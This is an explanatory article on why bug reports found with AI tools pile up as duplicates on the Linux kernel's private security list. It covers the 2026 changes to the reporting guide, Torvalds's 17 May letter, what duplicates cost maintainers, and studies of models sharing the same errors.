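# Why AI tools make Linux kernel security reports duplicate each other

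## How security reports reach the Linux kernel, and what Torvalds said in May 2026

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system. It controls a computer's hardware, divides memory and processor time among other programs, and enforces limits on what each user may do. It runs on Android phones, most web servers, and many routers, televisions and cars. A single mistake in its code can let attackers into a very large number of machines, so the developers keep a private email address, security@kernel.org, for reporting such mistakes. A small team of volunteers reads the messages sent to this address, which is called the security list.

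During 2026 the security list filled with reports of bugs that people had found with the help of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many were duplicates, meaning that someone had already reported the bug or the developers had already fixed it. On 17 May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into the kernel, wrote that people running the same tools were finding the same bugs, and that a bug found this way is hardly ever a secret. He wanted people to report such bugs openly, but people who find security bugs have usually told the developers in confidence and kept quiet until a fix exists.

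### How the kernel's developers divide the work

The kernel's source code has tens of millions of lines, far more than one person can know, so developers split it into subsystems such as networking, filesystems and graphics drivers. Each subsystem has one or more maintainers, who are responsible for it and review the changes other people propose, accepting or refusing each one. A proposed change is called a patch, and it is a plain-text email that shows which lines to remove and which to add. Maintainers pass the patches they accept up to Torvalds, who merges them into the main copy of the source, usually called his tree. He publishes a new version roughly every nine or ten weeks. In the weeks before each release, he publishes a release candidate every Sunday for people to test, with a short letter on what has changed. Linux 7.1-rc4 was the fourth candidate for version 7.1.

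Two other developers matter to the events of 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable kernels, the released versions that continue to receive fixes, and belongs to the security team. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the load-balancing program HAProxy, has also maintained stable kernels for years. He works on the security list and wrote most of the recent changes to the guide for reporting security bugs.

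Most kernel bugs are unrelated to security. For example, someone whose laptop has a crashing driver emails the driver's maintainers and copies the subsystem's public mailing list. To find the addresses, they can run get_maintainer.pl, a script included with the source code that looks up a file name in a directory of maintainers and prints the people and mailing lists responsible for it. Anyone can read the lists and search their archives, so a second person who hits the same crash can find the first report, see whether a patch exists, and add a detail or send nothing.

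### The private route for a security bug

A security bug lets an attacker do something the kernel is supposed to prevent, such as turning an ordinary user's account into one with full control of the machine. Whether a bug counts as a security bug depends on the threat model, the kernel's written statement of what it protects against. The kernel's documentation had no separate page for the threat model until May 2026. The private list exists because a public report would tell attackers about a security bug before anyone could install a fix.

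Under an older version of the reporting guide, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, people wrote to the security team, which brought in maintainers when needed. In *Documentation*, a set of patches dated 2 April, Tarreau (2026) attributed 80% of the team's work to identifying the subsystem a report concerned, looking up its maintainers, forwarding the message and answering the reporter. His new text asked reporters to write directly to the maintainers and copy the security list. Torvalds merged an update to the guide on 5 April.

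So in practice, a public report differs from a private one only in that its recipients include a public mailing list. The guide's sample command for the address script includes the --no-l option, which leaves the mailing lists out.

In early May, Emily Shepherd objected on the public oss-security mailing list that the guide never explained that option, and that most organisations share security reports only with people who need to know. She wanted every report to go to the security team alone. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, answered that the people who know the code have to write the fix, and that leaving everything to a tiny group "does not scale". Their exchange grew out of a quarrel over Copy Fail, a kernel bug that let a local user gain extra privileges. Shepherd called its disclosure pretty disastrous.

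Before the May changes, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* required reporters to name the affected versions, describe the problem, state any special conditions such as configuration or timing, and supply a reproducer. A reproducer is code or a series of steps that triggers the bug and so shows that it is real. The guide defined an issue that nobody can reproduce as not exploitable, and so not a security bug. It also asked reporters to check recent versions of the kernel first, since many reports concerned bugs that developers had already fixed. A tested patch was welcome but optional. Tarreau, in his April patches, described the team as "begging reporters for patch proposals", and thought most reporters did not know that a patch would help.

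When a report arrives, someone has to triage it, which means reading it, deciding whether it is valid, new and urgent, and getting it to the right maintainer. Kroah-Hartman said on 4 May that the team's members triage the report, bring in the developer who knows the code, and get a fix into Torvalds's tree as soon as possible. Tarreau, posting as wtarreau in *Nice post!* (2026), said in January that maintainers answer every forwarded report quickly and give it top priority, even when the bug is minor.

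After the developers have a sound fix, they may agree to an embargo, a short period during which the bug stays private while people prepare the fix for release. A reporter or an affected company can ask for up to seven calendar days from the start of the release process, or fourteen in exceptional cases. The guide allows this delay only to let companies test the fix and coordinate a large rollout. If a bug is already public, the developers release its fix at once. The emails about a private report stay confidential permanently, so someone who finds the same bug later can see the fix in the public source code but not the earlier report.

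Most users don't get their kernel directly from Torvalds's tree. Stable maintainers copy fixes from it into the versions they look after, and distributions (projects and companies such as Debian and Red Hat that package the kernel with other software) pass those fixes on to users. According to the slides in the Linux Foundation's *security stuff* (2023), developers pick one version a year as a long-term kernel and maintain it for at least two years, and the long-term version 6.1 was taking in 36 changes a day in 2023. According to the same slides, more than 80% of the world's servers run kernels from non-commercial distributions, so a private warning to the commercial vendors would miss most servers.

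Distributions have their own private mailing list, linux-distros, but its embargo rules conflict with the kernel's procedure. Its embargo period starts when someone first posts there, whether or not a fix exists, while the kernel team's starts only once there is a fix. The kernel's guide therefore warns reporters, in capital letters, not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Shepherd found the warning ominous, and Kroah-Hartman replied that this was the intention.

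The security team makes no announcements either. Its members consider their work done when the fix reaches Torvalds's tree. A separate group of volunteers assigns CVE identifiers, the numbers the security industry uses to track known vulnerabilities. They usually do this about a month after the fix appears in a public release, and they copy the description from the developer's note on the change, which Kroah-Hartman admits is sometimes "horrid".

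The guide told reporters to keep a bug off the public lists, but it already made an exception for bugs they had good reason to think were public or trivial to discover. Its example was a bug found by a widely available automated scanner that anyone could run again. Torvalds's argument in May amounts to putting bugs found with AI tools under that exception.

### How a language model searches source code

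A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text, including source code, first to predict how a text continues and then to follow instructions and solve problems. To find bugs with one, a person gives it part of the kernel's source and asks it to look for, say, code that keeps using a piece of memory after handing it back to the system. The model checks whether the rest of the code guarantees what each function assumes about its inputs, and lists the lines where an assumption could fail. Many people now run models as agents, with software that also lets them open more files, trace every call to a suspect function, compile the kernel and run a test program on it. If the test program crashes the kernel, the suspicion was right and the program can serve as the reproducer. A bug found with a model counts as AI-found whether the person steers the search closely or does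 little more than start a script that repeats one instruction for file after file.

Tarreau wrote in a patch description, quoted by Kroah-Hartman (2026) in *Documentation*, that AI tools can identify valid issues, but that reports nobody has checked by hand often lack context and speculate about how serious the bug is.

### April and May 2026

By the spring the team was receiving several reports a day, most of them correct. It was also seeing duplicates daily, which Tarreau said had "never happened before", in a comment the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April. Torvalds (2026) announced version 7.0 on 12 April in *Linux 7.0*, where he suspected that AI tools would keep finding corner cases for some time, and that the steady stream of small fixes across the kernel might be the "new normal".

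Tarreau's patches of 2 April dealt with security reports in general. His second *Documentation* series (2026), posted on 26 April, covered when to leave the security list off an email, which classes of bug need no private handling, and the minimum an AI-assisted report must contain. He presented it as an attempt to write down recent discussions on the security list, and expected to improve it in small steps. In a second version, posted on 3 May, he put the threat model in a separate document, as Kroah-Hartman had suggested.

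Torvalds replied on 6 May. He liked the patches and wanted to go further, with a plain rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". He argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools, without special hardware or state-level effort, is almost by definition not secret, and that keeping bugs out of public view only makes them harder to deal with.

Tarreau replied within the hour in the same *Documentation* thread (2026) that this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools himself to find bugs that nobody else had found, and in his experience success depended a good deal on how the person worked with the tool and even more on luck. He wanted to allow an exception for the rare reporter whose work nobody else was likely to have repeated. But he acknowledged that most reporters believed they had done something exceptional when the team could see that they had not, and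 he said he did not know how to word the exception.

The next day the kernel developer Peter Zijlstra proposed instead that reporters could publish a reproducer that crashes the kernel, but not a working exploit, meaning code that carries out an attack. Torvalds thought this was a good rule because it didn't rely on reporters to judge their own importance. "Because we all think we are special," he wrote, adding that people typically tell AI bots to act as experts, so the bots think they are special too.

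On 8 May Tarreau sent Kroah-Hartman a draft paragraph requiring reporters to treat any bug they had found with AI assistance as public, with instructions to withhold the reproducer. Tarreau listed "AI is public, from Linus and Greg" among the changes in the third version of the series, which followed on 9 May. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the series on 12 May. He asked Torvalds to merge it on 15 May, and Torvalds did so that day. In *Updating the security-bugs document*, Corbet (2026) wrote that the developers wanted the text out quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

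### The announcement of 17 May

Two days later, on a Sunday, Torvalds released Linux 7.1-rc4. His announcement, *Linux 7.1-rc4* (Torvalds, 2026), which the news site GamingOnLinux reprinted in full, begins as these letters usually do. He wrote that things looked fairly normal, if a fair amount of changes counted as the new normal. Drivers made up about half the patch, and graphics drivers were the largest group.

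Torvalds then turned to the documentation, writing that the "continued flood of AI reports" had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He attributed the duplication to "different people finding the same things with the same tools". He said people on the list were spending all their time forwarding messages to the right developer, or telling reporters that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier and pointing them to the public discussion.

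Torvalds called this "entirely pointless churn". He said that bugs AI tools detect are "pretty much by definition not secret", and that handling them on a private list is "a waste of time for everybody involved". He added that the private list makes the duplication worse "because the reporters can't even see each other's reports".

Torvalds wrote that "AI tools are great, but only if they actually help", and contrasted such help with "unnecessary pain and pointless make-believe work". He summarized the new documentation himself because it might be less blunt than he was. He said anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else has found it too. If they want to contribute something, they should read the documentation, write a patch and "add some real value on *top* of what the AI did". He did not want to hear from "drive-by" reporters who send in a random finding "with no real understanding".

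### The argument, premise by premise

Torvalds's reasoning, pieced together from the letter of 17 May and the email of 6 May, has five premises, though he never set it out in steps.

1. The tools are open to anyone. Torvalds is speaking of ordinary AI tools, and sets aside special hardware and the efforts of states.
2. People who run these tools on the same code find the same bugs.
3. Someone else has therefore probably found any given AI-found bug. The name for this is rediscovery: a second person finds the same bug independently, whether or not that person reports it.
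4. Only secrecy justifies a private list. If a bug is not secret, there is nothing for the list to protect.
5. A private list makes duplication worse, because reporters cannot see each other's reports and so cannot tell that theirs is the second or the fifth.

The German news site heise online, in *Linus Torvalds*, combined the first three points into one idea, that if one person can find a vulnerability with an AI tool, another can too. Together they imply that a bug found with AI is hardly ever secret, and the fourth point is that such bugs should therefore stay off the security list. The fifth is a separate complaint about the list and concerns the maintainers' workload more than safety.

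Torvalds concludes that people should report AI-found bugs openly, with a patch and a real understanding of the problem. Another copy of output that many people can get from the same tools is of little use to a maintainer, but a fix that somebody has understood and tested saves work. The Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* offers Kroah-Hartman as an example of the practice Torvalds has in mind. Kroah-Hartman runs his own bug-finding system, Clanker T1000, on a desktop computer. When it finds a bug, he writes the fix, takes responsibility for the patch and submits it in public.

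## What a duplicate report is and what it costs the kernel's maintainers

A report is a duplicate if the developers already know about the bug, either from someone else's report or because they have already fixed it. This is true even if the second reporter used a different tool, described the bug in different words and didn't know about the earlier report. Resending your own report doesn't create a duplicate. Under Tarreau's May changes to the reporting guide, a reporter who hears nothing for a week can resend the message and copy the security team.

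### Concurrent and late duplicates

A concurrent duplicate arrives while the earlier report is still private. Suppose one researcher reports a flaw in the kernel's Bluetooth code on Monday, another reports it on Tuesday, and the maintainers publish a fix on Friday. On Tuesday the only record of the bug is in the inboxes of the security team and the Bluetooth maintainers, so the second researcher could not find it in any public archive.

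A late duplicate arrives after the fix is public. A person might run a tool on last month's release and report a bug that Torvalds's tree no longer contains. They could have avoided the duplicate by updating the source code and searching the mailing lists. It makes sense to also count a report as late if a maintainer has publicly posted a patch that Torvalds has not merged yet, because the reporter could have avoided that duplicate too.

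Even careful reporters can therefore prevent only some duplicates. In July 2026 a group of bug finders proposed *VEGA*, a public system for reporting kernel bugs found with language models. They promised to check each finding against the public mailing-list archives and the current source before sending it. These checks would catch duplicates of bugs already reported publicly or fixed, but they would miss any bug that someone else had reported privately the day before.

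### Reports that are invalid or not about security

Whoever reads a report has to find out whether the bug is real, whether it is a security bug and whether it is new. A duplicate report describes a real security bug that someone has already reported. An invalid report describes a bug that does not exist. For example, someone using a language model might report that a function can write past the end of a buffer, when every caller in the kernel has already checked the length.

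Many other reports describe real bugs that have little to do with security. The threat model, which Tarreau wrote up as a separate page in May, is meant to help people recognise these. A bug is a security bug if it breaks one of the protections the kernel provides by default. The kernel keeps one ordinary user's files, memory and running programs apart from another's, and it stops users without administrator powers from changing the system's configuration, intercepting other people's network traffic or bringing the machine down.

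Tarreau then listed problems that developers still want to hear about but handle as ordinary bugs. One is a crash that happens when the kernel opens a deliberately corrupted disk image (a file holding the contents of a whole disk). The developers assume that the administrator controls the storage, so they generally don't treat such a crash as a vulnerability unless the documentation describes the filesystem driver as hardened against untrusted disks. Another is any bug that requires full administrator rights to trigger. An administrator who can crash the machine by writing to a protected device hasn't gained any power, because administrators can already switch the machine off. Tarreau also listed leaks of kernel memory addresses, because an attacker can't do much with an address alone.

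A language model may correctly find that a damaged disk image corrupts memory, but wrongly rate the bug as critical without checking who can supply the image. Tarreau advised reporters to have their tools read the threat model first.

According to the May guide, most bugs that reach the security team are ordinary bugs that someone has mislabelled. This is compatible with Tarreau's earlier statement that most reports are now correct, because a report can be correct about a bug and wrong about its importance. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that the guide still described most reports this way after the November rewrite. That is weak evidence about the months in between, since the sentence may have survived from the May text.

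A report can be both mislabelled and a duplicate. If five people report the same disk-image crash as a security bug, all five reports are mislabelled and four are duplicates. A better threat model could keep all five off the private list, but they might then go to the public list instead.

### Two symptoms of one flaw

Two reports of the same bug are harder to match when they describe different symptoms. Suppose networking code frees memory that another part of the kernel is still using. One researcher's test program crashes the machine, while another's reads a few bytes that belong to a different user. The two reports name different functions, and a search for the title of one would not find the other.

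These are still duplicates, because both symptoms come from the same mistake. A practical test is to correct that mistake and run both programs again. If both symptoms disappear, there was one bug. The fix has to be at the source, though. A maintainer could stop the crash by adding a check where it happens and leave the other researcher's leak untouched. The second report would then be useful, because it would show that the fix was incomplete.

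Suppose a programmer copied a faulty length check from one driver to another. A tool that finds the mistake in one driver will probably find it in the other, and the two reports may be nearly identical. But they describe separate bugs, because fixing one driver leaves the other broken, and the drivers may have different maintainers. The reporting guide asks people to send separate emails for problems in different parts of the kernel, even when the problems are similar, so a batch of similar emails may contain no duplicates.

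The guide also asks anyone who proposes a fix to add a "Fixes:" line, which identifies the change that introduced the bug. Two reports that point to the same change may be duplicates, but one change can introduce several bugs, so someone who understands the code has to compare the reports.

A similar problem arises when Torvalds's tree contains a fix but a stable kernel that people still maintain does not. A report that the stable kernel is vulnerable describes a known bug, but the stable maintainers need it because it shows that they have missed a fix. A report about a version that nobody maintains any more gives them nothing to do, and the threat model excludes it.

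### How many reports arrive, and how many are duplicates

The best figures come from the comment in which Tarreau reported the daily duplicates. He posted it at the end of March 2026 on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, and the reader rgmoore (2026) replied to it in *Significant raise of reports* on 31 March. In the passage that Willison quoted, Tarreau wrote that the security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to about ten a week over the following year, and since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, with Tuesdays and Fridays the worst. Five to ten a day is 35 to 70 a week, at least eleven times as many as two years before.

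Tarreau attributed the rise to ten a week entirely to "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman had estimated only about one report a week that an AI had made up. They may have been thinking of different months or meant different things by a worthless report. Tarreau qualified his numbers with "maybe" and "probably", so they are best read as estimates by someone who sees the mail every day.

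Kroah-Hartman said in late March that about a month earlier "the world switched" and the reports began to describe real bugs, according to The Register's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. Tarreau also found most of the reports correct by then, and he wrote that the team had brought in more maintainers to help. The duplicates he saw came from pairs of people using the same or slightly different tools.

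On 29 April Clemens Lang wrote on the oss-security mailing list that separate groups using language models were reporting the same issue before its embargo ended. Lang was not writing about the kernel in particular, but Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied the next day that the kernel's developers were also receiving duplicates before they could merge a fix, even though that took only a few days.

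On 6 May Tarreau told Torvalds that the number of duplicates had "exploded" over the last few weeks, with up to three reports of one issue within two days. On 8 May Tarreau wrote that the team had seen about one duplicate a day in the previous week and that some bugs had two duplicates, meaning three reports in total.

If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day in early May, one duplicate a day would be 10 to 20 percent of the total. That is a lot for a problem Tarreau had never seen before 2026, though most reports would still be first reports. The share was smaller if the total had grown since March, and larger if Tarreau was thinking only of bugs that several people reported within days of each other, which would leave out late duplicates. Torvalds complained about late duplicates in particular in his letter of 17 May, but he gave no number for them.

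Kroah-Hartman spoke about the subject several times later in the year, but his published material has no newer count. His slides for a conference in Korea, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, list how the team has adapted, including funding for a full-time developer to help with the security list. Netdev's website has the abstract of a July keynote with the same title, which he prepared for networking developers. It describes the networking subsystem as "taking the brunt" of the reports.

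Figures do exist for CVE identifiers, however. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* counted 64 for the kernel in January, 191 in February and 171 in March. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports that by late August Kroah-Hartman was showing more than 1,500 for version 7.2, compared with about 500 for many 6.x releases. But a bug receives one CVE however many people report it, so these figures exclude duplicates. They reflect how many different bugs the developers have fixed, including many that never went through the security list.

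The security list's traffic has also become harder to interpret, because since May experienced reporters have been able to write to larger maintainer teams without copying the list. The list could become quieter while maintainers receive just as many duplicates. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November Torvalds thought the surge of AI-prompted patches might have peaked, but he was discussing patches rather than security reports and was not counting duplicates.

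### One bug reported three times

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each run an AI tool on the kernel and find the same flaw in a network driver. All three report it only to the security list.

Ana's report arrives on Monday. A volunteer on the security team reads it to find out which file and kernel versions it concerns and what an attacker could do. This can take a while because AI-written reports are often long and full of formatting marks that make plain-text email hard to read. Tarreau wrote that the team sometimes tells people to shorten a report and send it again. Ana's is readable, so the volunteer looks at the code, checks that an ordinary user could trigger the flaw, and runs her reproducer. The volunteer then searches the list's archive and the driver's recent changes for an earlier report, finds none, looks up the driver's maintainer, forwards the report and lets Ana know. The maintainer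 puts other work aside and starts on a fix.

Ben's report arrives on Tuesday. His tool described the line where the driver overwrites memory, while Ana's described the crash that follows, so the subject lines have little in common. A different volunteer is reading the mail that day and also has to read the report, check the code and run the reproducer. The volunteer finds Ana's email by searching for the driver's name, but can't easily tell whether the two reports concern the same flaw, so forwards Ben's report too and asks the maintainer to compare them. The maintainer stops working on the fix to make the comparison. Someone then tells Ben that the team knows about the bug, without sending him Ana's confidential emails. If Ben included a patch, the maintainer has another one to consider. If he was planning to publish his finding, the team has to persuade a second person to wait.

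Chloe, working from a slightly older copy of the source, reports the bug the following week, when the fix is already in Torvalds's tree. A volunteer reads her report and runs her reproducer on the current kernel, but nothing happens. Either Chloe is wrong or somebody has fixed the bug, so the volunteer has to go through the driver's recent changes to find out which. The volunteer finds the fix, checks that it covers her case, and sends her a link to the public discussion, the kind of reply Torvalds complained about in May.

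Only Ana's report led to a change in the kernel. The team still had to read, check and answer the other two. A volunteer who remembered Ana's email could have dealt with Ben's in a minute, but memory helps less when there is a lot of mail. Adding maintainers spreads the work, but it also makes it more likely that whoever reads a duplicate never saw the original.

Handling reports privately also adds some work. In January, Tarreau, posting as wtarreau, observed that some maintainers who receive their first forwarded report are especially careful not to make a mistake or reveal anything too early. When a volunteer forwards a duplicate without recognising it, the maintainer may needlessly take the same care over a bug that somebody has already fixed.

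### Why a correct duplicate can cost more than junk

A report that is obviously wrong, such as one that refers to a function that doesn't exist, is quick to reject. Kroah-Hartman told The Register that the worthless reports of earlier months had been "kind of funny" and hadn't really worried the kernel team. He had more people to help handle them than Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg's team had stopped paying rewards for bugs because of worthless AI reports.

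A correct duplicate passes all the checks that would stop a junk report, because the code contains the flaw, or did until recently, and the reproducer works on the version the reporter used. A reviewer may therefore do most of the work before learning that the report is redundant. Good reports in general can also take up a lot of time. According to LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026*, Stenberg was by then spending hours a day on AI-generated reports that he considered really good, and he found it hard to complain about them because they identified real problems.

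This comparison holds only for junk that is easy to recognise. A detailed report that is subtly wrong can take longer to handle than a duplicate, because the reader has to rule out every way the bug might occur. Such reports are still common. Kroah-Hartman wrote in his slides that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. In the abstract of an October talk, *From Findings to Fixes* (2026), the security researcher Yuan Tan, whose company had triaged more than 1,000 kernel bugs, described a similar mixture of false alarms, findings without a working reproducer, duplicates, and bugs that fail to appear under the conditions the report gives.

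Meanwhile it has become much cheaper to produce a report. LWN described an experiment by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His short script went through a project file by file, each time asking Claude to find a vulnerability and write down the most serious one. Kroah-Hartman's slides showed a similar command, along with a case study by an unnamed person who analysed 200 targets in three days. The person paid about $10,000 to use the model and got 108 verified critical findings, or roughly $93 each. The slides do not identify the targets, so the cost of finding a kernel bug may be quite different. But a person can start such a search without knowing the code and leave it running overnight.

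Reading reports has not become easier in the same way. LWN reported that Carlini's team had more than 500 kernel crashes that looked exploitable and were waiting for a person to review them. After that review, the security team would still need to triage each real bug, and someone would need to write a fix and see it through the kernel's usual process. A finder who skips the review saves time but leaves the work to the maintainers. If three finders skip it for the same bug, the maintainers may have to review the bug three times.

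The maintainers could use language models to read the reports, and Jacob, a bug reporter who posts under the name ROI AI, has argued that security teams should use them to analyse private discussions. But the models make enough mistakes that a person still has to check their answers. Confidentiality is another obstacle. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman told people never to upload information that isn't public and recommended running models on their own machines, so a volunteer who followed his advice would not paste an embargoed report into a commercial chatbot.

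Tarreau saw one hopeful explanation for the flood of reports. In a passage that rgmoore quoted, he suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing new ones, so the developers might be working through a long backlog. Unlike a first report, a duplicate takes up the developers' time without helping to reduce that backlog.

### When duplicates help to set priorities

Jacob disagreed that duplicates are only a burden. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) called them "a good sign for prioritization". He had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, and wrote that the maintainer who started the discussion had not yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. He thought people were exaggerating the problem. A dozen reports to another project are weak evidence about the kernel, where the people who read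 the mail were seeing duplicates every day. His point about priorities still deserves an answer.

A bug that two people find independently within a few days is probably easier to find than one that only one person has reported. An attacker may find it just as easily, which is a reason to fix it sooner. The second report may also contain a better reproducer or show a more serious effect of the same flaw. If a maintainer is unsure whether the first report is right, a second one makes it more believable, although two people using the same model may have received the same wrong answer.

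A duplicate report helps only when developers can choose what to fix first. If maintainers already give every forwarded report top priority, as Tarreau said in January, a duplicate can't move a bug any higher. It also helps only while the bug is unfixed. Chloe's report in the example above came too late to affect when anyone wrote the patch, though a run of such reports might persuade a distribution to ship the fix sooner. And if nearly every AI-found bug gets a second report, a duplicate no longer makes a bug stand out.

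A bug can also be easy to find without being dangerous. Ten people may find the same harmless missing check in an old driver while only one finds a flaw that gives any user full control of the machine. A maintainer who sorted bugs by the number of reports would fix the harmless one first. It makes more sense to judge the possible damage first and use duplicates to choose between bugs of similar severity.

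The idea would suit a collection like Carlini's 500 unreviewed crashes much better than a list where people try to answer every report immediately. If an outsider reported one of those crashes, his team would have a good reason to review it next. On the security list, someone has to read and compare two reports before knowing that they match, so the team has already done most of the work a duplicate creates by the time it learns anything from it. Still, one reason not to discourage reporters too strongly is that nobody outside the list can tell whether a private report is the first or the third. Tarreau kept a sentence in the May guide telling people who are unsure whether a bug qualifies as a security bug that the team would rather triage a borderline report "than miss a real vulnerability".

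## Why different people's AI tools find the same bugs

Torvalds's first two premises are that anyone can use the tools, and that people who run them on the same code find the same bugs. The first is true of most of the tools, since anyone can pay for access to a commercial model or download another capable model and run it on their own computer. The second is based on the mail the security team received. The guide that the developers adopted in May, which Slashdot quoted, says that bugs found with AI tools "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that parallel discovery was still the reason for the rules after the November rewrite.

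Torvalds attributed the overlap to people using the same tools. There are several other possible causes, and the right advice depends on the cause. If the overlap comes from using the same model, a reporter could avoid duplicates by switching to another one. If everyone is searching the same part of the kernel, searching elsewhere would help more.

### One code base and a few underlying models

Everyone who searches the kernel for bugs reads the same source code, so they can all find the same mistakes. But the source had already been public for decades when Tarreau began to see duplicates every day, so something else must have changed.

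Many people now search for bugs with the same few models. A company that sells a security scanner may write its own interface and instructions but still send the code to Claude or GPT, so two people using tools with different names can be using the same model. Tarreau noticed that when two people reported the same bug, they had used the same or slightly different tools, but he did not say which models those tools ran on.

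Models from different companies also resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because repeatedly choosing the same wrong option probably reflects a shared misconception, while agreement on a right answer may not. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even across companies. Switching from one leading model to another may therefore bring less variety than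 people expect.

Two later studies also report that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the models differed in which questions they got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions and describes their confident errors as partly shared. That sample is very small, and one comparison, based on 12 questions that both models got wrong, was not statistically significant.

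A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, while a kernel bug could be anywhere in tens of millions of lines. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to the kernel's. It describes a system, built at IBM Research, that turns past security fixes into rules, lists every place in a program where a rule might apply, and asks a language model whether each place contains a bug. In an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, the system listed 8,115 places for the models to check. One run of a small model, gpt-5-mini, reported 78% of the bugs that the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reported. Two runs of gpt-5-mini overlapped by 79%, so changing the model made almost no more difference than rerunning the same one.

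This probably overstates how much two independent searchers would agree, because every model received the same list of places and the same rules. The agreement was also between OpenAI models. On the same list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 8 bugs and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36, while gpt-5-mini averaged 134.

Duplicates may arise mainly because the models have all become good enough to find real bugs, which is a simpler explanation than shared misconceptions. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, gave his impression of that one project in May, and it fits this explanation. He wrote that Samba receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs, but that the invalid reports had so far all been "invalid in their own ways". If duplicates came mainly from tools making the same mistakes, Samba should receive the same false alarms repeatedly.

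### Similar prompts and published workflows

In late April, oss-security participant Bachmeyer, whom Clemens Lang quoted, argued that a language model will give similar results to people who ask similar questions. Bug hunters have little reason to ask very different questions. The obvious request is to find a vulnerability in a given file, and Carlini's script did little more than repeat that request for every file in a project.

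People also copy each other's methods. In a reading list published on 4 May, the security training site PentesterLab (2026) recommended Niels Provos's article *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, which describes a ready-made workflow for finding vulnerabilities. (A zero-day is a vulnerability developers do not yet know about.) A person who adopts such a workflow also adopts the decisions built into it about which files to read first, what to count as a finding and when to give up.

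Those decisions can matter as much as the model. Wu and colleagues tested several bug-finding systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. They scored each system on 64 vulnerabilities that wolfSSL's developers later disclosed, counting one as found if the system named the right file and function. Anthropic's system and one from the payments company Visa both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's found 15 of the 64 and Visa's found 3. People who use the same model with different software around it may therefore get quite different results, and using the same popular published workflow would make their results more similar. Nobody outside the security team can tell how many kernel reporters use such a workflow.

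### Searches concentrated on networking

Two people with identical tools will rarely report the same bug if one is reading filesystem code and the other a sound driver, but researchers don't spread out evenly across the kernel. In July, Kroah-Hartman told networking developers that their subsystem was being hit hardest by the flood of reports. He didn't explain why, but networking code is an obvious place to start for a researcher who wants a serious finding. It handles data from strangers, so a bug there may let someone attack a machine remotely.

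The kernel's size makes that choice more important. The system from IBM Research had about 8,000 places to check in Pillow and nearly 77,000 in FreeBSD, another operating system. Someone with a limited budget may be able to search only part of a program that large, and if most people choose the same part, they are likely to find the same bugs.

AI-assisted work also happens in other parts of the kernel. The Russian news item *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) lists four vulnerabilities in Intel's i915 graphics driver whose records credit AI-assisted analysis. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF, which lets users load small programs into the running kernel, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. These examples do not show what share of the reports in each subsystem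 are duplicates. Networking may receive more duplicates simply because it receives more reports of every kind.

### Familiar mistakes and variants of recent fixes

Language models are also better at finding some kinds of bug than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, and compared the results with the findings of Snyk Code, a conventional code scanner that Snyk sells. The models reliably found well-known kinds of bug, such as commands built from a visitor's input. They did worse on missing resource limits and on mistakes that occurred in several places, where they often reported one instance and missed the rest.

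In one application, all 25 runs found the same four flaws, including a password written into the code. All 25 also raised the same false alarm about code that merely looked like a textbook vulnerability. They reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but there was no database, and the function only printed the query and returned an empty list.

The kernel is written mostly in C, and the same familiar mistakes recur in its code, such as using memory after freeing it, writing past the end of a buffer, or forgetting to release a lock. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers wrote 135 rules about how code should use certain functions and found 22,568 apparent violations in the Linux kernel. They checked 400 by hand and confirmed 246 as vulnerabilities. So when the developers publish a fix, anyone can show it to a model and ask where else the same mistake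 appears in the kernel. Two people who do this on the day of the fix may well independently report the same new bug within hours of each other.

### New models and same-day reports

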